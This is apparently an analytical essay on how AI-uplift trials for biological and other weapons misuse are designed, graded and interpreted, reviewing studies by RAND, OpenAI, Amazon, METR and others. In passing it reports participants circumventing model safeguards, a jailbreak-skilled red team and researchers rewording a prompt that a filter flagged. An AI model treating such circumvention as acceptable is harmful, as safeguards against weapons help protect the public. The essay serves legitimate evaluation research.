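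A sample that is large enough overall may still be too small for one label. If the model matches the agreed human label on 180 of 200 steps, its true rate of agreement is probably between 85% and 93%. If only 20 of those steps came from web pages and the model matches 18, the range for that label is about 70% to 97%. A team that keeps each expert's original label, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does in its benchmark, can also check whether the model agrees with each expert about as often as the experts agree with one another, though scripted logs remain the better test of accuracy.

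A model may also refuse to read a log about a weapon, or skip the passages that matter most. OpenAI's filters flagged the prompt that Zhang, Yin and colleagues used for the o1 model, even though their logs concerned ordinary questions, and the researchers had to reword it. The red team study should therefore count refusals and not treat them as "no model contribution". The team may also have to run the coder on its own computers to keep dangerous material from leaving the study.

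For now, it seems safer to use a language model to search the log than to assign the credit. The model can list the places where a step's content appears, including paraphrases, with the time and an exact quotation for each. A grader can check each entry quickly. The grader should also search part of the log by hand, since the list won't show what the model missed.

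## What did logs and participants say had helped, and did the trials agree?

A grader who finds a step in a chat log still has to judge whether the chat made a difference. Some trials allow a partial check on such judgments, because researchers measured people's performance with and without AI and also collected records or statements about how they worked. In two such trials with models from 2025, novices worked on biology tasks. A third, also with 2025 models, tested whether experienced software developers could tell how much AI helped them on their own projects, though it did not involve misuse.

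Companies have since released stronger models, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the gap between what people reported and what researchers measured may persist.

### What happened to the novices' results

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five laboratory tasks: pipetting, growing cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which four people (5.2%) did in the arm with models and five (6.6%) did in the internet arm. The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

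The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. In the arm with models, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet arm. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was a significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. In molecular cloning, their success rate was 2.8 percentage points lower than the internet arm's.

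The lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within a task follow one another. Everyone who reached the fourth step had also reached the third, so an early lead carries over into the later counts, and more people with models started the tasks in the first place. If the steps in each task were so closely linked that they amounted to a single comparison, the arm with models would lead in all four tasks by luck one time in 16. The 22 steps amount to somewhere between four and 22 independent comparisons. Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got and put the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

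Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect when 57 novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and film, each did many tasks, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one task in one condition. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them.

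The researchers call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The share of correct answers rose about 3.5-fold. Even the low end of the interval is a large effect. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, because a model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but a person growing cells also has to handle them without contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy.

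### Where the transcripts fit the results

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models seemed to help with cell culture but not with cloning, and the chats show a plausible reason. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models often got both wrong.

The explanation matches the results task by task, but Hong and colleagues do not say how they coded the transcripts or whether different readers agreed. Readers who already knew the results may have looked harder for errors in the cloning chats, so a fairer test would have people who did not know the results count the errors in both sets of chats.

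Requests for materials are firmer evidence, because each has a recorded time and is either right or wrong. For the cloning task, participants had to choose from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Those with models made their first request sooner, but the two arms made correct requests at similar rates. An analyst might correctly trace one participant's list to a model, and the model may well have helped the participant write it faster, but the comparison gives little reason to think it made the list more likely to be right.

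The logs also show that participants with models ran fewer internet searches than participants in the other arm, and spent more time with the models than on any single website. The models seem to have replaced some searching, so participants may not have needed the models for every step the models supplied.

Heavier use of the models did not significantly predict success in cell culture, though we might expect it to if the models helped. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words). Those whose use per session was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

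Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and more success. But the interval is too wide to rule out such a link, since it includes odds more than two and a half times as high. The comparison also isn't randomised. People who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. Keen participants may use the models more and also work harder at the bench, which could make the models look more helpful than they were.

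The number of images participants uploaded did not predict success either, but that count is incomplete because the researchers could not export files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all model use. Some of the 40% of participants who appear never to have uploaded an image may have uploaded one to Claude.

### When novices did worse than the models alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave their questions directly to the models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422.

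The pattern did not hold on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. On questions about human pathogens, assisted novices and the average model scored almost the same (0.413 and 0.411).

The researchers suggest that novices sometimes relied on the models too little. A participant might have received a correct answer and rejected it, or led the model to change it. They might also have asked a poor question, or picked a weaker model because they did not know in advance which one would score best. The logs could help distinguish these cases, which scores alone can't do. For each wrong final answer, an analyst could check whether the right one had appeared in the participant's chats. Zhang and colleagues do not report this analysis.

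It would be worth doing for a misuse study as well. If a model offers a correct step and the participant leaves it out, the plan gets a low score and the step never appears in a table of credited steps. A more trusting participant, given the same answer, would have included it. A developer deciding what its model should refuse would want to know about that answer.

One participant noted that two models had contradicted each other about a detail, so the participant did outside research to settle it rather than simply accept either reply. That probably improved the answer, but the same caution can lead someone to reject a correct reply.

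### What participants thought had helped

In exit surveys, participants in both arms of the laboratory trial most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the arm with models, YouTube was named more often than any individual model, but it might not have been named more often than all the models combined, because people who found models most helpful could have named different ones.

Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which seems reasonable. The logs are inconclusive about the participants' preference. People who searched YouTube more had somewhat higher odds of success in cell culture (1.45, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.18), similar to the estimate for heavier use of the models. Both arms could watch YouTube, so it may have helped everyone a great deal without explaining any difference between the arms.

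Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the first group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. The internet arm had not used models during the trial, and its growing faith in them could have come from its own difficulties.

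Zhang and colleagues asked participants after each task what had been most useful about the models. The most common answers were explaining concepts (35%) and finding information (25%), and only 12% chose detecting errors. Participants who said they were 100% confident in their answers scored about 0.45 on average with models and about 0.35 without them. The models seem to have brought people's confidence closer to their performance, but people who felt certain were still wrong more than half the time.

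Participants may also have had problems they didn't mention. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards. This figure came from written reflections, and the suggested questions asked about unhelpful or frustrating moments but not specifically about refusals. Some of them may have met a refusal, rephrased the question and not thought it worth mentioning. The query logs would be a better place to count refusals.

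### How strong is the evidence for error correction?

The reflections led Zhang and colleagues to suggest instead that error correction may explain the improvement better than explanation or gathering information. They estimate that access to models raised the share of responses describing the correction of a major error by 37.2 percentage points, but they found no significant difference in "independent explanation" or "independent research".

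This is weak evidence that participants misjudged what had helped them. One reason is that the confidence interval runs from 5.6 to 66.5 points, so the true difference could be small or very large.

The coding method raises further doubts. A language model read what participants wrote after each task, but not their chats, and applied a list of codes such as "major error correction" or "frustration". The researchers did not tell it which condition a participant was in, but many reflections would have made this obvious, since only participants with models could describe using them. Zhang and colleagues report no check of these codes against human coders.

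People with models also wrote longer reflections, averaging about 92 words, compared with 41 for people without. A longer reflection has more room to mention a corrected error, even if the writer corrected no more of them. The researchers asked people with models several extra questions about what the models had done, which would encourage such details.

A simple count gives a much smaller gap than the 37.2 points that Zhang and colleagues estimated with a statistical model. The coder found major error correction at least once for 16.9% of participants with models and 10.3% of those without, a difference of 6.6 points. Zhang and colleagues warn against using these shares to compare conditions, and their estimate weights questions and tasks differently. But their estimate is more than five times the simple difference, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

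The definitions of the codes cause the most trouble for the researchers' conclusion:

| Code | What it records | With models minus without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Major error correction | The participant finds and fixes a mistake that would change the outcome | +37.2 points (5.6 to 66.5) |
| Independent explanation | The participant gives their own reasoning | +2.4 points (−12.7 to 17.4) |
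| Independent research | The participant looks something up without a model | +9.2 points (−10.4 to 28.5) |
| Mechanism explanation | The participant explains how a biological process works | +20.6 points (3.1 to 35.9) |

The code for independent research excludes anything done with a model, and the code for independent explanation covers only the participant's own reasoning. The lack of a clear difference between the groups on these two codes therefore can't show that the models' research and explanations made no difference. The codes for help from a model, such as asking it to explain something, apply only to participants who had one, so they can't be used to compare the groups. Participants with models were ahead on the code for explaining a biological process. The models' explanations may have helped, as participants said.

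The code for error correction doesn't show where the correction came from either. Correcting a mistake that a participant spotted while rereading their notes gets the same code as correcting one that a model pointed out.

The coder seems to have made mistakes. It applied the code "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of participants in the condition without models, who had no model to refuse them. The rate in the condition with models was only slightly higher, at 24.7%. The coder may have misread remarks about not having a model, or the code may have covered something broader than its name. A human check of a few dozen reflections would probably have caught either problem.

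The half-hourly best guesses that Zhang and colleagues collected would suit this question better than the reflections. The researchers could count how often a wrong guess became right in each condition and check whether the correct answer had just appeared in a chat.

### Developers who believed they were faster

We can't easily check what participants in the novices' trials said had helped, because nobody measured the separate effects of YouTube or explanations. A trial with software developers allows a more direct test because participants estimated the same effect the researchers measured.

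*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers recruited through METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. The developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in models.

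| Who estimated the effect of allowing AI | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| Economists, forecasting | −39% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| **Measured in the trial** | **+19%** |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need about 46 minutes with AI, and afterwards they thought they had needed 48. The measured effect corresponds to 71 minutes.

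The measured times were also self-reported. After each task, the developers wrote down how long it had taken, which only required them to keep track of one piece of work. To say how much time AI had saved, they also had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. The trial instead used the tasks done without AI for that comparison.

A participant who says "Model 2 saved me on step B" is making the harder kind of judgment.

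The developers also recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of these recordings by hand, 29% of the total working time, in slices of about ten seconds. They used the labels, along with interviews, surveys and data from the projects, to examine 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. Some concerned time lost to using AI, and others concerned the limits of the tools, the developers' skill without the tools, or flaws in the experiment. The researchers found evidence for five reasons and against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing.

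Even very detailed recordings thus left almost half of the possible explanations open. The recordings can show where the time went with and without AI, but the researchers did not vary the 21 factors at random, so they are more confident that AI slowed these developers down than they are about why. They also caution that the result may not apply to other developers or later tools.

### METR's later trial

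The later tools seemed to give a different result. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer AI. Returning developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, the trial will underestimate the average benefit. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

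The follow-up changes what we should believe about AI's effect on developers, but the mistaken estimates in the first trial were still mistaken. Someone who said "20% faster" both times would have been wrong in early 2025 and might be about right later, without having become any better at judging the effect.

Uplift studies could have the same recruitment problem. If people who depend on AI refuse to join a study that might require them to work without it, the participants will be those who need it least. A step-level record doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it also provides no measured comparison to correct what participants believe about the help they received.

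### Why people misjudge what helped them

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered an explanation for such mistakes in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people often have no direct access to the reasons for their own behaviour, so when asked, they give a plausible theory and sincerely mistake it for an observation.

In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

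Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier that comes close to step-level attribution. Participants had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When someone was stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Many people then quickly saw that they could tie a weight to one cord and swing it towards the other. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after repeated questions. Some participants had first seen a hint that Maier knew to be useless, and they credited that one.

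A red team's log can contain a hint that the participant later recalls as their own idea, such as a search term that a model mentioned in passing. The participant may also credit a long and impressive explanation that had no effect on the plan.

Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that participants often give the same reasons for their behaviour as outsiders who have only heard a description of the situation. If so, participants' answers may come from general beliefs and not from anything they noticed. The METR results fit this pattern. Economists and machine learning experts who had done none of the tasks made the same kind of mistake as the developers. The developers' estimate moved only from 24% to 20% after they did the work.

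Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right about their reasons, especially when the real cause is obvious and looks like a plausible one. A few years later, in their work on thinking aloud, Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the failures arose because researchers had asked people to explain themselves afterwards. They thought people could report much more accurately what they were paying attention to at the time.

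Red-team interviewers can help analysts more by asking participants what they remember than by asking what helped. The answer to "Had you seen this value before you opened the chat?" may be wrong, but the browser history can sometimes confirm it. To answer "Did the chat help?", participants have to theorize about cause and effect, which the analyst can judge from all the evidence.

The team can also ask people in the internet-only arm what they think a model would have helped with, as Zhang and colleagues did. If they rank the possible benefits in the same order as people who had models, the rankings may reflect what everyone expects from AI. A match would be a reason not to assign credit on the word of the participants who had models, though it wouldn't prove them wrong.

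### Did the process evidence agree with the averages?

The three trials give different answers:

| Trial | Average effect | Records of the work | What participants said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | No clear difference in completing the core tasks; a possible gain in cell culture | Useful instructions for cell culture; frequent errors in cloning | YouTube helped most; confidence in the models fell |
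| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Logged queries, but no published analysis of which answers helped | Explanation and finding information helped most |
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks took 19% longer | Recordings and other data supported five of 21 explanations | AI had saved 20% of the time |

The transcripts from the laboratory trial come closest to explaining an average effect. They fit both the possible gain in cell culture and the lack of one in cloning, as do the timed requests for materials. The participants' falling confidence in the models also fits the weak overall result.

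In the developers' trial, participants reported a large benefit in the final survey, but Becker and colleagues measured a loss. Zhang and colleagues' participants were clearly right that the models had helped them. Whether they were right about how the models helped remains open, because the coded reflections are too unreliable to disprove their account.

Much of this evidence is exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction made in advance. Hong and colleagues pre-registered their main outcome, but their analysis of the 22 steps was exploratory, as were their comparisons of how heavily people used the models and YouTube. They had specified their other subgroup analyses in advance. After seeing how few people finished, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval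 from 0.74 to 2.62. Exploratory results can be right, but researchers who examine many patterns will find some that arose by chance.

A new trial could test the explanation from the transcripts by giving a third arm the same models plus a tool that checks sequences and lists of materials for mistakes. If those mistakes limited how much the models helped, this arm should do better at cloning than people with the models alone, and about as well at cell culture.

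## Does expert-level help from a model produce better plans than the control group's?

Even if an expert judges a model's answer to be as good as a specialist's teaching, a participant who reads it may write no better a plan than someone with a search engine. Researchers can check how often this happens by scoring both the answers and the plans. Two early studies, both from January 2024, scored the plans or written answers of people with and without a model and found no clear improvement.

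### Two results from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at the research organisation RAND in which 12 three-person teams each planned a biological attack for one of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

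Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, so that a high score in one could not fully make up for a low score in the other. A plan scoring 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan scoring 3 and 3 gets 3.0.

Plans made with a model averaged 3.30, and the control group's averaged 3.52. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about one point, but the researchers estimate that detecting one of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. No plan was good enough to count as "satisfactory".

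Differences between teams seemed to matter more than the models did. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and both teams with models outscored it. Each scenario had only one internet-only team, so a team like this could change the whole comparison for its scenario.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students working alone. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage from the initial idea to release. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. None of the differences was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although the difference in total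 accuracy would have been significant if it were the only one tested.

The experts may have gained more because of the model they used rather than their expertise. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

The experts' answers also became more complete, by 0.82 points, and the students' by 0.41. OpenAI suspects that part of this increase arises because a model produces long answers full of relevant details, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail, recognise that it matters and still leave it out. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the writer didn't know a detail or just didn't write it down.

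Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, and others used only GPT-4. OpenAI logged participants' messages to the model and the web pages they visited, but its qualitative analysis covered only ten expert and ten student responses. We therefore know roughly how much people used GPT-4, but not which correct steps came from it.

Both results concern models from 2023. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that current models do increase the risk, and that inadequate benchmarks and too much reliance on hands-on knowledge as a barrier can create a false sense of security. The argument draws on a historical case study, so it is a reason to run new comparisons but cannot replace them.

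### When a troubling answer is already online

The RAND researchers also read all the chat logs for troubling answers. They called an answer "unfortunate" if it was potentially problematic or inappropriate, and reserved "harmful" for answers that could substantially increase the risk from an attacker. They describe four of the more troubling answers, which concerned the choice of agent, production, delivery and avoiding detection. They judged that similar information was already available on public-health websites, in academic journals or in popular media, and concluded that the models had added little.

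This check shows that the content exists elsewhere, but not that the participant would have found it. A researcher who already has the model's answer knows exactly what to search for, which the participant may not have known. In the invented example, the participant found the page for step B only after Model 2 suggested a search term. The internet-only teams' plans are better evidence, because they show whether people without a model found the same step in the time available.

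Mouton, Lucas and Guest considered the other teams too, and saw no answer containing critical information that gave the teams with models a meaningful benefit over the internet-only teams. But there were only four internet-only teams, so a step missing from all their plans could still be one that many people would find.

One team was encouraged that its model had helped it identify a dangerous agent, but the researchers point out that Wikipedia and several public-health websites describe the same agent. The model may well have supplied this step without being necessary for it.

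The highest-scoring plan among the 15 teams, at 5.24, came from an additional team skilled at getting around models' safeguards. After reading the chats and talking to the team, the researchers credited the plan's biology mainly to careful reading of academic papers rather than to greater help from the model. They also found that the team had not relied on the model for its central tactics.

This is an early example of attribution changing how researchers interpret a result, although they give only an overall judgment, not a record of each step. The score itself may be too high. Only four experts graded this plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point gives 4.74, below the best regular team's 5.11.

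The regular team that was happiest with its model's information in the first scenario wrote the lowest-scoring plan of the 12. This is one case, but it fits the other evidence that people are poor judges of how much a model has helped them.

When RAND published the study, its researchers also stated their conclusion more strongly than they did in the report. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes them as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". In the report, they describe no substantial advantage within the limits of the method, and acknowledge that the results could not disprove the existence of risk.

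### Expert-level instruction in four domains, clear uplift in one

Gupta and colleagues measured both the model's instruction and the plans, on a much larger scale. Amazon and Nemesys Insights invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. For three of the four domains, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum. The study ended up with 527 usable red teams, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 531.

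The crossover group had the model only on its second day, the treatment-only group had it from the start, and the control-only group never had it. Each group had 35 to 49 people in each domain.

The researchers chose the agent and target for everyone, so the study does not measure help with those decisions. Participants planned only the later phases.

Each plan received four to six blind gradings. Another expert graded the plan if two scores differed by at least three points on the 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimated probability. The researchers then averaged all the scores. Two experts could put a plan's chance of success at 10% and 39% without triggering another review, a gap almost three times the difference that counts as material uplift. The score of any single plan is therefore rough, but averaging over dozens of plans makes the comparison between groups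 much steadier.

The experts graded each phase as if every earlier phase had succeeded, so a model's help with deployment can show up in the score even if the plan's production phase would fail. Under OpenAI's accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in the same category. That rubric might therefore miss the benefit of a model that helped only with a late step.

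The main results were:

| Domain | Ratings at expert level or above | Red teams with at least one instructional conversation | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 97.8% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 96.0% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 97.0% | No |

The chemical and radiological domains had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The chemical result shows that a high share of expert-level ratings does not guarantee material uplift, but four domains are too few to estimate how closely the two measures are related.

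### What the first two columns measure

For the first column, experts used a four-point scale from far below expert level to beyond it. Expert level meant that of a teacher with a relevant PhD and experience explaining technical subjects to non-experts.

The paper is inconsistent about what the experts rated. One passage describes them rating each model-assisted plan, but the threshold and part of the results refer to conversations. A rating of the plan would also reflect the participant's work, since a participant can turn excellent advice into a poor plan or combine mediocre answers into a good one. A rating of the conversation would not show whether the participant used the advice.

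The chemical results make more sense if the ratings describe the instruction rather than the whole plan. Technical experts gave the chemical plans made with the model an 11% chance, on average, of delivering the weapon as intended. A plan with so little chance of working could contain expert-level instruction, but it would be odd to call the plan itself expert-level.

Neither column includes a control group. The experts applied this rating only to material produced with the model, so we don't know how the internet-only plans would have scored. A figure of 69% would suggest a small benefit if 60% of the internet-only plans had also reached expert level, but a large one if only 5% had.

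The second column comes from a keyword search. The researchers made one list of instructional words, such as "procedure" and "steps", and another of scientific and technical words, such as "gram" and "liter". A conversation counted as instructional if at least one of the model's responses contained a word from each list. By that rule, a bread recipe could count. They chose this method partly because it would rarely miss an instructional conversation, but they don't estimate how often it counts a conversation that isn't instructional.

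The percentages are also shares of red teams, not conversations. Participants had about 19 conversations for every plan made with the model (6,829 conversations for 353 plans). If each conversation had only a 16% chance of qualifying, independently of the others, about 96% of red teams would still have at least one that qualified. The percentages show that nearly all red teams received something that looked like technical instruction, but don't measure how much each team received or whether it was useful.

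### How demanding is the test for material uplift?

Gupta and colleagues made two comparisons for every score. They measured "generative" uplift by comparing plans written with the model from the start against all the first-day plans written without it. They measured "revisionist" uplift by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

A score counted as material uplift only if the improvement in both comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale. In the chemical domain, revised plans improved on operational measures but did not meet these criteria.

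These rules make a false alarm unlikely, but they can also miss a real effect. The chemical domain had 45 people in the treatment-only group and 92 in the combined comparison group. Suppose the plans' estimated chances of success have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the researchers corrected for 29 scores, roughly the number in the rubric, the observed difference would have to be at least about 11.4 points to be significant. If the model truly added 10 points, the observed difference would be that large only about a third of the time, and the result would still have to pass the other comparison.

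The standard deviation is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that the study could plausibly miss an effect of this size. The paper's "no material uplift" means the plans didn't pass its test, which is weaker than showing that the model had no effect. OpenAI worries about the same problem in its own study, because missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

The grading instructions could also have hidden some of the benefit. Graders were told not to mark down a plan for using short bullet points if they were fairly sure that the participant could have added detail with more time. This rule reduces the advantage of a model's long-winded prose, which was a concern in OpenAI's trial. But graders may have been generous to participants who wrote short answers because they knew nothing more.

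The radiological plans also passed the study's reliability test, which takes its pass marks from known plots by non-state actors. Three of 42 radiological plots led to the use of an agent, so the pass mark for delivery was 7%. The chemical pass mark was 55% (214 of 387 plots), and the biological one was 26%. The lower of the two expert panels' averages for the radiological plans was 23%, which easily passed but would have failed in either of the other domains. The test doesn't subtract the control group's results, so passing it can't show that the model improved a plan.

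Small trials often report a ratio instead of a difference. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial in which Anthropic combined a controlled comparison with expert red teaming, using 8 to 10 people per condition. The reported uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios are hard to interpret without the control group's score. If the control group scored 4 out of 100, a ratio of 2.53 would mean a score of about 10 with the model, a gain of about 6 points that still leaves a very poor plan. If the control group scored 20, the same ratio would mean a gain of about 31 points.

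### What the same person's two plans can show

The crossover group allows a more precise comparison because each person is their own control. People differ a lot in how well they plan, which adds noise to comparisons between separate groups. If the standard deviation is again 20 points and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.8, the average change for 45 people has a standard error of about 1.9 points, roughly half the error in the comparison between separate groups.

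The design also shows where a plan changed. An expert might give production the same score before and after revision but raise deployment by two points. An analyst can then start with the deployment passages and look for their sources in the second day's chats.

The improvement may not come from the model, because a second day of work also gives people time to notice mistakes, and nobody revised a plan that day without the model. If the average accuracy score for production rose from 4.0 to 5.5 with the model, but would have risen to 5.2 with web search alone, the model would account for only 0.3 of the 1.5 points. A fourth group revising with web search could measure how much plans improve without the model. Also requiring generative uplift gives some protection against crediting the model for the effect of extra time, because the first-day sessions lasted six hours for everyone.

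In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift had opposite signs, and both changes were statistically significant. People who already have a plan may correct details without rethinking a poor approach, while those who start with a model may adopt a better or worse approach from it.

The treatment-only group may also have had no web access, since the paper says that participants without the model had a search engine "instead". If so, the study compares a model alone against web search alone, whereas the trials by RAND and OpenAI compared web search alone against web search plus a model. The crossover group would have used both sources, one on each day. A model that is excellent for some steps and poor for others would then help the treatment-only group less, because its members could not look up the rest.

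The study's most urgent recommendation is to investigate "why and where" the model provided generative uplift in the radiological domain. The clearest gains there were in the technical scores of plans written with the model from the start. These plans have no earlier version to compare with, so the crossover design can't show which steps came from the model, and an analyst would have to trace them through the chat logs. Amazon changed the model and retested it, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest is evidence that the changes worked as a whole, but it doesn't identify which steps had put the model over the thresholds.

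### A difference that rests on one participant

In the trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3. Ten people with no background in science or engineering were assigned to each model and had five hours to write a laboratory protocol using only that model.

The expert graded each protocol on 14 indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the protocol got through the stages in order. The team left several important indicators out of the rubric so that it wouldn't reveal dangerous information. A protocol with a high score could therefore still lack a critical step.

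The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would be about 1.1. If the same person had been in the Beam group and scored just as well, Beam would have looked like the more dangerous model.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, though it recognises that the trial is small and the result not statistically significant. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked with only the internet and the samples are too small to rule out fairly frequent success. With one nonzero score among ten people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, and with two it could be from about 3% to 56%.

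The low scores are striking because both models did well on a test of practical laboratory questions about human pathogens. Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. People with Beam may have done worse because it refused more often, or the difference may be due to chance.

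Tracing the three nonzero protocols would be fairly easy. Participants were supposed to use only one source, so if they followed the rules, each correct step came from the model or from what the participant already knew. For the person who scored 56, an analyst could check whether Kimi K3 gave the key steps unprompted or answered unusually good questions, then send the same questions to Beam. If Beam answered them just as well, the high score was probably due more to the participant than to a difference between the models. If Beam refused, its safeguards would be a plausible explanation for the difference in scores, although the participant might have reworded the questions and tried again.

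The 17 protocols that scored zero may be more useful to trace. The chats behind them could show whether the models refused, gave wrong answers, or gave correct answers that the participants left out. Reflection could respond to each case differently. If participants left out correct answers from Beam, someone more capable might use them.

Even perfect tracing of all 20 protocols would not show how often novices in general would succeed with either model or with only a search engine.

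## How can a step-by-step record and a comparison between arms both be right and still differ?

An analyst who traces successful plans may find that a model supplied most of the critical steps, while a comparison between arms suggests that access to the model barely changed how many people succeeded. Both findings can be correct. In a hypothetical trial, 200 people are randomly assigned to two arms of 100. One arm plans with a model and the internet, and the other with only the internet. Forty people with the model write a plan that would work, compared with 35 without it. Analysts trace the 40 successful plans and find that the model supplied three of the four critical steps in every one.

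A gap of five people could easily arise by chance, and measuring it to within two percentage points would take about 4,500 people per arm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat 40% and 35% as exact.

### The chance that a successful participant needed the model

The probability of necessity is the chance that a participant who succeeded with the model would have failed without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give limits for it that apply to any randomised trial, including the invented replay of step B, where they were 57% and 100%. If *a* is the success rate with the model, *b* is the rate without it, and *a* is at least as high as *b*, then:

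(a − b) / a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

The lower limit here is 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125, and the upper limit is 0.40 / 0.40, or 1. So the share of successful participants who needed the model could be anywhere from one in eight to all of them.

The range is this wide because nobody took part in both arms. The 100 people with the model fall into four groups, and the trial fixes only some of the totals. Three of the possibilities are:

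| What would happen to each person | Model spoils no plans | Model spoils 15 | Model spoils 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without the model | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with the model | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Succeeds only without the model | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Fails with or without the model | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| **Probability of necessity** | **0.125** | **0.5** | **1** |

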